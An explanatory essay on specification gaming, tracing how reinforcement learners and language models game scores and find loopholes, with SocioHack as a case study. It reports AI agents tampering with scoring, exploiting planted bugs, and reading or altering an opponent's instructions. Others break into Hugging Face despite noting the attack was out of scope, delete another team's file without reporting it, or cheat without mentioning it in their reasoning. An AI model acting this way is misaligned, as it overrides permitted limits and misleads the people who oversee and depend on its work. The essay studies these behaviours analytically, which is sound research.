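The program that steered the boat in CoastRunners gamed its score blindly, as similar learners do, because it had no information about what a race is for. Language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict human writing, also game their scores, but they can usually explain what a race is for and why driving in circles defeats the purpose. They often have the knowledge that strategic understanding requires, though it is much harder to show that they use it when they cheat.

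### How reward strengthens an accident

Reinforcement learning can turn a rare accident into a habit, even if the program doesn't understand what the reward is for. Suppose a program uses a trick by accident in 1 of every 100 attempts, and the trick earns twice as much reward as the intended method. Suppose each round of training also makes a method more common in proportion to the reward it earned. The odds of using the trick start at 1 to 99 and double every round. The program uses it in 56% of attempts after seven rounds and in 91% after ten.

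A method the program never tries stays at zero, however much it would have earned. A blind learner therefore settles on the best method it happened to try, much as Alchian's market can select only from what firms have done.

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that such a program wants reward. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the program, and each adjustment strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The finished program may contain nothing that represents reward. If someone disconnected the reward after training, the boat would go on circling, because nothing would be adjusting the program any more. A program that has a concept of its own reward could still learn to pursue it, but showing that one had would need separate evidence.

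METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) draws a similar distinction for language models. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, does not reward them for their scores, so if they cheat in its tests, the likely reason is that cheating earned reward in training and the behavior carried over.

### Mistaking a barometer for the weather

Blind learners can also manipulate an indicator as if it caused the thing it indicates, a familiar error in human policy. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a small example in which a dog has to decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. The dog earns 8 points for going out without a coat in sunshine and 4 for wearing one in rain, loses 8 for either wrong choice, and loses 1 each time it waits. A barometer in the house helps predict the weather, but it has a button that sets the reading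 to "high" regardless of the air pressure.

When a high reading is genuine, the chance of sun is 82%, so going out without a coat earns about 5.1 points on average. After a button press, the chance of sun is only 50%, and going out without a coat earns zero points on average.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C is "on-policy", meaning that it learns only from the behaviour it is currently following. It waited for a genuine high reading, never settled on pressing the button, and averaged 4.15 points. DQN is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour from experience it gathered while behaving differently. In all ten runs it learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05 points. DQN did not make this mistake when the learners could see the air pressure directly.

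Ashton suspects that the cause was DQN's memory of past experience, which mixed genuine high readings with forced ones. If two thirds of the high readings in the memory are genuine, going out without a coat on a high reading appears to be worth 3.4 points, so pressing the button appears to be worth 2.4 after the one-point penalty for waiting. That is more than the 1.8 points from putting on a coat when the reading is low. In reality, pressing the button only loses a point.

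This was one simple problem, and the two algorithms differ in several ways, so it doesn't show that on-policy learners are generally safe. It also isn't specification gaming in the usual sense, because the reward correctly described what the dog wanted and DQN raised the barometer reading at the expense of that reward. But both learners faced the same rules and neither had any concept of weather, so the difference in their behaviour came from how they learned, not from their incentives.

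### Old puzzles for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on nine small puzzles that AI safety researchers designed in 2017 for simpler learners. In each puzzle, an agent moves around a grid. In five, the observed reward that the agent collects differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The hidden reward therefore serves as an audit measure. The models received a text version of the grid and a list of moves, but no description of the goal, the rewards or the safety rules.

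In one puzzle, a short route crosses a forbidden square, and crossing it lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward but only 13.4 of hidden reward. In another, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can make them all look watered instead. The same model averaged 13.3 points of observed reward and 3.4 of hidden reward on that puzzle. The researchers did not train any of the models on these puzzles.

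The results from a simplified boat race are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, noted this in its written reasoning, and carried on. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking. But GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4 points of observed reward, while another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and earned 24.1. Moving back and forth was a poor way to raise even the observed score, so GPT-5-mini may have failed to understand the task.

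Good behaviour can be accidental too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score in a puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. In its reasoning, it misidentified the square that could switch it off as an object to collect.

The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), directly on some of the puzzles. Before training, these models scored badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between them. After training, the two largest went back and forth over one rewarded square in the boat race, earning about 22 points of observed reward and close to zero hidden reward.

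The training method compared attempts in groups of four and strengthened those that scored above the group's average. If three attempts go back and forth and earn 22 points each, while the fourth explores the course and earns 10, the average is 19, so training strengthens the back-and-forth movement and discourages exploring. If all four go back and forth and earn the same, none beats the average, and the comparison doesn't change the behavior. A full series of laps would have earned about 50 points, but the models never tried it.

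Çağatan and Zhao tried prompting the model to explore, rewarding individual steps more precisely, giving it a longer record of its own moves and adding randomness, but none of these solved the problem. They blame the models' initial competence, since a model that quickly finds some points nearby is less likely to discover anything better. If so, a model's prior knowledge can make blind reinforcement settle on an exploit sooner.

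### Sales quotas, customer ratings and planted loopholes

On tasks closer to ordinary work, models game in ways that would look familiar in an office. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by including invalid ones. In another, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. If it leaves out the link for 40% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 30%. In a third, a coding task includes a faulty test, so a program can pass every test only by giving a wrong answer.

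All the leading models tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%, which would raise a rate of 10% to between 13% and 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

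Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into a task to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether training rewarded similar tricks or encouraged a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

All six models tested at different reasoning settings gamed more often at high effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Neither impulse nor deliberation explains all of these results, because more time to reason might make a model reconsider cheating on impulse but should increase cheating that comes from deliberation.

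Telling a model not to use a particular trick reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely gamed anyway. It almost eliminated false sales but worked less well in the coding tasks. Whoever gives such an instruction must also already know the trick. In a data-entry task with a missing file, permission to skip impossible items brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. Much of the gaming in that task therefore seems to have happened because the models had no acceptable way to report failure. Soviet managers with impossible plans faced a similar problem.

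One weakness of such studies is that somebody often has to judge whether a model cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting loopholes in text-based games such as Wordle and having software record when a model used one. They tested 12 models on 21 games, played in series of three. The average rate, counting any series with at least one exploit, ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. Four of the models show how much the result depends on the loophole:

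| Model | Looked up a hidden answer | Used a bug in the game | Read the opponent's instructions | Changed the opponent's instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Grok 4.1 Fast looked up hidden answers more than any other model but never changed its opponent's instructions. A single average hides such differences, so it is a poor guide to what a model will do with a new kind of loophole.

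In further experiments with five models, harder puzzles generally led to more gaming. This fits John and colleagues' view that agents drift towards whatever raises the score with the least effort, since a shortcut saves more effort when a puzzle is hard to solve honestly. Forbidding hacks reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Warning a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed less when warned.

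Roth and colleagues also asked whether the models exploited loopholes deliberately. As evidence, they note that models that had used a loophole once almost always used it again in later games. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but a blind habit would produce the same repetition. The standard instructions didn't say whether players could look at other files, so some models may have treated the hidden answer as permitted help. Their stronger evidence is written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

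### A range from 0.8% to 62.8%

The differences between models are even larger in tests from December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

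The individual figures are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate of 4.1%. But uncertainty on that scale can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the highest and lowest rates. Differences in how careful companies are don't fully explain it either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning and imperfect scores. If those ingredients alone determined how much models game, the rates would be much closer together. The tracker's results therefore count against the idea that frequent gaming is inevitable, but not against the weaker idea that some gaming will always remain. At a rate of 0.8%, a model would still cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. The theorem on reward gaming is compatible with both ends of the range because it doesn't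 predict how often a system will game.

Greater ability doesn't seem to determine how often a model cheats either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill that allow a model to attack some systems but not others. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but the rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Even if a more capable model cheats no more often, it may find exploits that are harder to notice or do more damage.

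A developer might lower a model's measured rate of cheating without reducing how much it actually cheats. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder to prepare a model for those specific items. However, keeping the items private does not help the tests detect cheating they would otherwise miss.

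### Can a model tell that the user would object?

OpenAI's o3 gives the clearest early evidence that a model can game a task while having information about the user's intention, which the boat program lacked. METR gave o3 programming tasks in 2025 and found that it sometimes interfered with the scoring instead of solving the problem. After o3 produced one such plan, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

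Instructions did little to stop the cheating. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in most attempts even when told not to, and in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. The human testers had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

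The ten answers show that o3 could recognize the problem when asked about it. Strategic understanding also requires the agent to use that knowledge when choosing what to do. A person who overeats out of habit can still say, when asked, that it's a bad idea. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so its judgement was not always reliable even afterwards.

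Reasoning that agents write before they act seems more promising as evidence. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents, working on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes similar cases in the AISI tests, in which one model raised concerns about a prohibited action before carrying it out and another made exceptions to rules it had recognized.

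These passages are hard to explain if the models had no information about the rules. But a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of the computation that produces its actions. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and one rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. When asked afterwards, models said less than half the time that their actions had been wrong. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

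A model's written reasoning can also include steps that did not affect its action. A model that has learned from human writing how people talk themselves into breaking a rule could write a similar justification even if it would have taken the same action without it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned opportunities for gaming more often after reinforcement learning. They could not tell whether the models considered these opportunities more or only wrote down what the earlier models had processed without mentioning. For some models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

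A better test is to change what a model has been led to expect and see whether its actions change.

### Timing, concealment and expectations

Unlike simple learners, language models often game a task on their first attempt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. In the first round, before any agent could see what others had done, 33% cheated after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. This would be good evidence of strategic understanding in a person new to the job, but it is much weaker evidence in a language model, because training may already have rewarded thousands of similar tricks.

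Whether a model conceals its gaming is limited evidence of whether it understands what it is doing. The o3 model described its methods openly in its reasoning and answers, even though it could recognize that the user would object. Later models may hide more without having planned to deceive, because developers have had time to penalize the cheating they could see.

How a system responds to being checked comes closest to showing whether it games blindly or with understanding. In the gridworld puzzle with a supervisor, the language models took the forbidden route whether or not the supervisor was there. They may have been indifferent to inspection, or they may not have recognized that anyone was checking, because the researchers had not told them what the supervisor's symbol meant.

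Vaid came closer by showing agents a teammate's cheat and changing only its label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most still copied one marked as rejected. The difference suggests that the agents' behaviour depended partly on information about how their work would be judged. A blind learner that had received no reward or penalty of its own in the task would not respond to the label unless earlier training had taught it to. But an agent that chose its actions mainly by what it expected a judge to accept should have avoided the rejected cheats more consistently.

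Much of the cheating Vaid found looks like imitation. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Fraud may have spread among Soviet managers in a similar way.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in situations designed to tempt it, though the situations themselves had not changed. This resembles the reverse of a false rumour of an inspection, which leads people to expect scrutiny that never comes. The experiment is the best sign here that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it appears to be watched. But it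 concerns harmful actions in general rather than the gaming of a score, and altering a network's internal activity may have other effects.

The evidence thus suggests that language models game with partial understanding. They change how they game in response to instructions, labels and signs that they are being evaluated, which the boat program could not do. But they also keep gaming when the instructions forbid it and when the cheat is labeled as one that will fail, which is more like a habit than a plan.

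### Why language models are not independent witnesses

Language models learned from what people wrote, including accounts of exam cheating, tax avoidance and false sales reports, and research papers about machines that game their rewards. If models game scores in the same way people do, they may have learned it from this text. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence that gaming doesn't depend on the substrate than it would be if models had not learned from people.

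Gaming by an optimizer can be much weaker evidence for substrate-independence if the optimizer learned from human writing. Suppose a new kind of optimizer has a 90% chance of gaming its score if gaming is substrate-independent, and a 30% chance if gaming depends on something peculiar to people. Seeing it game then triples the odds in favour of substrate-independence. But an optimizer that learned from human writing could have picked up gaming from people, so its chance of gaming might be 80% even if gaming is peculiar to them. Seeing it game would then raise the odds by only an eighth.

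Çağatan and Zhao worried about a narrower form of this problem. Their puzzles had been public for years, so a model might recognize one and imitate the safe behaviour it had read about. They kept their prompts bare to reduce this risk, but bare prompts can't remove what a model has already learned. Training on human text can therefore make a model look better behaved as well as worse. It also complicates SocioHack, an experiment on whether a model trained under human rules finds the loopholes that people found.

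Training text cannot explain all of the gaming, however. In three of the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the second model was trained directly from the first with reinforcement learning, so both had learned from the same initial text, yet the second gamed more. In the gridworlds, the smaller models showed a gap between observed and hidden reward only after training on the observed reward. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the gaming, although it may have done so by strengthening tendencies the models had learned from text.

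To separate the influence of human examples from that of the reward, researchers would have to train a language model on writing that contained no accounts of gaming and then reward it with an imperfect score. This would be very difficult, because stories about bargains, excuses and broken rules appear throughout ordinary human writing. Learners that never processed any text, such as the boat program, provide more independent evidence. Their behaviour supports the claim that gaming can arise without human examples, but it cannot show that a machine would develop strategic understanding without them.

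## Does a machine trained under human rules find the loopholes people found?

Regulators often amend a rule to close a loophole that people have found, so the amendments record how people gamed the original rule. SocioHack, released in June 2026 by researchers at King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute, uses these records to check whether language models find the same loopholes. The researchers restored real rules to their state before amendment and trained models to score well under them. If a model finds the same loopholes as people did, the rules themselves may determine how they are gamed, regardless of whether a person or a machine is gaming them.

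### Seventy-two sets of rules

SocioHack has 72 simulated environments. The 32 historical ones come from real rules on matters such as share sales by company insiders, bankruptcy, drug patents and credit-card rewards. For each, the researchers removed the later amendments, which they call patches, and kept them as the answer key.

Another 20 environments are synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote them from a human example, building each around one or two of ten known types of loophole, and people checked the results. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, with the same points, rules and mechanics in an invented world. In one example, a hospital becomes a "restoration sanctum" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 460*).

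The main model, Qwen3-30B, received a description of the institution, its own role, the rules in force and a list of what earned or lost points. Its instructions were to get a high score, and they did not mention loopholes. It wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, decided which actions the plan involved, predicted their consequences and added up the points. When a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a new rule to close it, which applied from the next round. Each environment had ten rounds of six plans, and the researchers used the scores to train the main model by reinforcement learning.

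The researchers compared this with three methods that left the model unchanged. Best-of-N sampling drew many plans from the model. Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of rules each round. Evolutionary prompting had a language model combine and alter the best plans so far. The table gives each method's recall, the share of patches in the answer key whose loophole at least one plan exploited.

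| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, where 90.85% of its plans matched a real patch (its precision). The historical percentages are consistent with ten patches per environment, or 320 in all. If that total is right, reinforcement learning recovered 196 patches and best-of-N sampling recovered 172. If each patch were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

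The comparison with iterative prompting is better evidence for training, because both methods received new rules as loopholes were closed. Reinforcement learning recovered 59 more historical patches than iterative prompting. But it matched evolutionary prompting on the synthetic rules, and did clearly worse than sampling from the untrained model on the fictional ones. The researchers point out that these environments each concentrate on a planted loophole, so there is little else to find.

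Four other models, trained in the same way, recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical patches, so the result isn't limited to Qwen3-30B. However, all four recovered fewer patches after this training than Qwen3-30B did without it.

### What closing a loophole did

Runs in five historical environments continued for 100 rounds. The best scores usually came early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. In the airline environment, the models found 65 loopholes and the simulator added 54 new rules. Many of those rules blocked a plan's wording but not its basic trick, so the next plan used the same trick in more compliant language. American job-training centres adapted in a similar way to the 90-day limit on open cases.

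When the penalties in the historical environments were multiplied by factors from 0 to 20, heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many patches the model eventually recovered. This may be because the penalties applied to outcomes such as a suspended account, and a plan that stays within the letter of the rules may never incur one.

Clark calls the models' high scores "totally unsurprising" because the tasks mostly test ability. This is a fair objection to using SocioHack to measure how willing models are to misbehave, since the instructions asked for points and a model whose plan earned them within the rules was following instructions. But ability is the right thing to measure when testing whether different optimizers find the same loopholes.

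### Shared rules or shared reading

If the rules determined the exploits, we would expect this overlap with human loopholes. When Hanoi offered a bounty on rat tails, people cut off the tails and let the rats go. Anything that tries enough ways to collect that bounty should eventually do the same, even if nobody tells it about Hanoi.

The same overlap would appear if the model were remembering loopholes from its training data. Language models learn from human writing, and people have written a great deal about loopholes notorious enough for regulators to close. One plan from the airline environment matched nine of the ten historical patches. It combined several well-known ways of buying cheap tickets and called one of them by the name travellers already use, which the model probably read rather than invented.

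The high precision also fits both explanations. The rules may have had few loopholes, nearly all of which people had already found, or the model may have mostly written down loopholes it had read about, in which case nearly all its plans would match the record. Best-of-N sampling found more than half the patches without any training on the rules, so the model could probably already find most of what reinforcement learning recovered.

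A model may fail to reproduce a loophole that appears in its training text. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes from public sources. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal of each scheme, and a tax lawyer graded what the models proposed. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, since a thorough search found no precedent for it. The public descriptions of the known schemes were almost certainly in the training text, but they leave out the details that make a scheme work. By contrast, hobbyists have published detailed instructions for SocioHack's credit-card and airline loopholes.

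Loopholes that nobody has written about are a better test. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers plant subtle flaws in real statutes, for example by narrowing a definition so that the law no longer banned conduct it was meant to ban. The best of six models found the planted flaw 10% of the time. Diakopoulos (2026) reports in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* that the test had nine puzzles, four of which no model ever solved.

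The difference between 10% and 61% should not be attributed to memory alone. Each puzzle had one right answer that depended on tracing definitions through a long statute, whereas a SocioHack model had 60 attempts and could match a patch with a fairly broad plan. The models in the puzzle study also date from mid-2025. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who more recently used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law, none of which, as far as the researchers know, had been recorded before. Models can therefore find loopholes that are not in their training text, although their knowledge of how loopholes work may still come from it.

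### How far the fictional worlds help

The researchers built the fictional environments to stop models from relying on what they had read about real institutions. The results are some evidence against the simplest form of the memory objection. If the model needed to recognize a hospital or a school before it could recall how people game one, it should have done worse in the fictional environments. With best-of-N sampling it did better, recovering 60.60% of the patches there, compared with 44.15% in the synthetic environments with the same planted loopholes. With reinforcement learning there was almost no difference.

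But the rewriting changed only the names and the setting, so while the fictional set guards against memory of particular institutions, a model can still draw on the kinds of trick it has read about. The ten types of loophole come from earlier writing about institutions, and the researchers' examples include police who are judged on clearance rates and choose the easy cases. A model that has read about schools removing weak pupils from a test can apply the same idea to a school for wizards.

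A model trained only on the historical rules did better in the synthetic and fictional environments than models trained on those environments directly, by more than 15 points in the best case. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best of several versions saved during training. Remembering a particular airline loophole would be little use in a fantasy guild, so training seems to have strengthened something more general. The same doubt applies here, since the model could have learned a way of searching any set of rules or become readier to use a stock of human tricks.

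### Language models as simulator and judge

Gemini simulated the consequences of these plans, which were never tried on a real regulator, court or airline. It also judged whether each plan matched a patch. The researchers checked both the simulations and the matching against human judgement. Gemini's label matched the final human label for 93 of 100 pairs of plans and patches. People accepted its interpretation of a plan in about 90% of their assessments, but for plans in which it had recorded at least one action, both assessors accepted the interpretation only 74% of the time.

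The 93% figure applies to single pairs, but recall depends on many pairs, because one match is enough to count a patch as found. If the judge wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly count a patch as found about a third of the time after comparing it with 20 unrelated plans. The true error rate could be much lower than 2%.

A match also doesn't show that the plan would work. The judge checked whether a plan targeted the loophole that the patch had closed, which is easier than deciding whether a court would allow the plan. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues had language models grade complete tax schemes, the grades agreed poorly with the lawyer's (rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48). The researchers also deliberately broke 36 schemes, and Claude 4 accepted 20 of them as viable.

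The model might also have been gaming the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, the researchers showed it 441 pairs of plans, each with one success and one failure, and asked which the simulator would prefer. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the loopholes did not just exploit the simulator's preferences. The result rules out the model using knowledge of those preferences to game the simulator, but reinforcement learning could have trained it to exploit them without that knowledge.

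The same result suggests that the model is unlikely to have reached its better plans by calculation, since it couldn't predict which of two plans would score higher. When the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It may not have distinguished a rule from its purpose, or it may have treated anything within the rules as acceptable. In either case, much of the search looks closer to trial and reward than to a scheme like the one in Ovruch.

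### Did the loopholes appear in historical order?

The researchers also report that the model's discoveries tended to follow the order in which real regulators had acted. The detailed evidence comes from a single environment, on American drug patents. The first rule the simulator added resembled a reform Congress passed in 2003. The next rules resembled limits that followed from a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled proposals that Congress had not enacted by 2026.

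Only two of these steps have a date when they took effect, and a random ordering of two steps is right half the time. Counting the unenacted proposals as a third step lowers that chance to one in six, but across 32 environments this would still produce about five perfect matches by luck, so a single match is weak evidence. The researchers call the pattern a tendency, not a guarantee.

If further cases confirmed this pattern, the machine might still be reproducing loopholes from its training data, since people have had longer to write about the older ones. Alternatively, some loopholes may be easier to find than others, so both people and machines find them first. That would support the idea that the rules determine the exploits, and an experiment could test it using new rules that nobody has written about.

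### A cleaner experiment

The experiment would give the same new rules to people, a language model and a learner that has never processed human text. Parts of it already exist. Sadler and Sherburn suggest drafting a new bill with deliberate flaws, so that models cannot look up the answer. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a goal and a conflicting, ambiguous instruction in purpose-written scenarios. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues built an evolutionary algorithm that could serve as the learner without text. It starts from types of asset, taxable entities and rules for exchanging assets, then generates sequences of transactions and ranks them by a fitness score.

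The new rules should be small enough to write as a computer program. The program would calculate both the score and a hidden measure of the goal, so researchers would not need a language model as simulator or judge. They could generate the rules partly at random instead of starting from a list of known tricks, then search every possible sequence of actions to find all the exploits, including ones nobody planted.

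People and the language model would read the rules in plain words, while the third learner would receive only the available actions and its score after each attempt. All three would get the same number of attempts, and the program would close each exploit in the same way for everyone. The first attempt would be the best evidence of strategic understanding, because it comes before any feedback. In a second version, the instructions could announce inspections that never take place, to see who changes their behaviour.

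Suppose a set of rules has 20 exploits, and people and the learner without text each find ten. If their discoveries were unrelated, about five would overlap. An overlap of nine or more would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 times, and shared reading could not explain it because the learner had no text. The researchers would also need to run a purely random search. If that found the same ten exploits, they were the easiest to stumble on, and the overlap would not require learning or understanding. If the language model's exploits matched people's much more closely than the other learner's did, human text would be the likely reason.

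Such an experiment would leave out much of what makes real rules exploitable. Rules written as a program have no vague words and no judge who can reject a clever reading, and translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes a lot of work (Blair-Stanek et al.). People would also bring experience with other rules, which no invented setting can remove. Some might see an exploit and decline to use it, so the researchers would have to ask them what they noticed as well as record what they did.

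## What can be predicted about an optimizer of unknown design?

Suppose a hospital starts to judge a new scheduling system by a number, and nobody outside the company that built it knows how it works. Outsiders can forecast whether the system will game the number only by analogy with known cases, such as schools, factories and the boat-racing program. The language models in SocioHack may have resembled people only because they learned from people, so resemblance alone is not enough to justify the analogy.

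### When an analogy supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this argument as an example of very weak support. Reid had no evidence that a planet's moons or rotation had anything to do with life.

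More similarities do not always make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But the argument for life on ancient Mars is better, because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good analogy. The two cases must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected to the predicted feature, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to the old one. The encyclopedia calls these requirements too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no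 cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction.

Paul Bartha's version is looser. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and the new case must have no known difference that would break this connection. In known cases of gaming, the connection is that whatever raises the score gets rewarded or selected, whether or not it serves the goal. This doesn't require people, so a system without people could still game its score. But a prediction that the system will hide its methods may fail Bartha's test, because some kinds of concealment require knowing what inspectors look for.

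The philosopher John Norton doubts that general criteria can determine whether an analogy holds. He thinks each analogy depends on a particular fact about both systems that somebody has to check. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists, but objects that the shared fact is often what the argument is meant to establish. This is a problem for an unknown optimizer, because the fact to be checked is whether the score changes its behaviour. An observer can often check this without inspecting the optimizer's internals, by finding out what its principal does with the score.

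It also helps to have several known cases, but only if they are independent. A hundred retellings of the Delhi cobra story amount to one doubtful case, and 20 language models trained on much the same writing are not 20 independent cases. The cases should also vary, to rule out rival explanations. If every known case were a Soviet factory, central planning might be the cause. But gaming also occurred in Chicago's classrooms, which had no central planners, and in the boat-racing program, which had no concept of a race.

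Digital evolution, in which researchers breed computer programs by copying and varying the successful ones, is another kind of optimizer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes that researchers had previously passed on by word of mouth, and reports that evolution sometimes exposes hidden bugs in code. Because these are anecdotes, they add variety to the evidence but do not show how often evolved programs exploit bugs.

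### Four questions to ask

Anyone arguing from analogy is tempted to list the similarities that suit their conclusion. An observer can limit this bias by settling on the questions before looking at the system. Four follow from the earlier cases, beginning with John and colleagues' two conditions:

1. Does the score affect what the system does, or which versions of it survive?
2. Are there ways to raise the score that bypass the goal?
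3. Can the system's search reach them?
4. Do they cost less than serving the goal?

A principal usually knows whether a score affects training, purchases or renewals. Testing the measure can reveal loopholes. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes essay-grading software that gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. A tester who tries this can find the loophole before any student uses it. If the software rejects the gibberish, that proves less, because other kinds of gibberish may still get high marks.

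Whether a system can reach a loophole depends on how it searches, which is harder to find out from outside. It is also easy to misjudge whether an exploit is worth the effort, because the return on the next unit of effort matters more than the average return. In the earlier two-task example with faking, half of the agent's motivation comes from the score. If faking becomes only half as productive, the agent still spends about 0.5 of its 10 units of effort on it, because a little faking adds more than further work on the measured task. An agent can therefore put some effort into an exploit even if honest work is generally a better way to score.

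Frequent gaming is likely only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If an observer is 90% sure of each answer and the possible errors are independent, the observer can be only about 66% sure of all four.

### A system the score has never touched

Suppose a city forecasts river levels with a program that nobody has changed for ten years. This year a magazine starts ranking such programs by how often their forecasts are accurate to within 10 centimetres. The city ignores the ranking and the program cannot respond to it, so an observer who knows nothing else about the program's design can predict that it will not game the ranking.

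The program's rank could still be misleading because the measure is bad, even though nobody has gamed it. If the river is calm on 330 days a year, a program that always repeats yesterday's level will be right about 90% of the time and miss every flood.

Wang and Huang accept that their model does not apply to an agent that ignores its evaluation, and add that alignment training would be useless on such an agent. But a system can respond to one score during training and ignore another introduced later, as the river program does.

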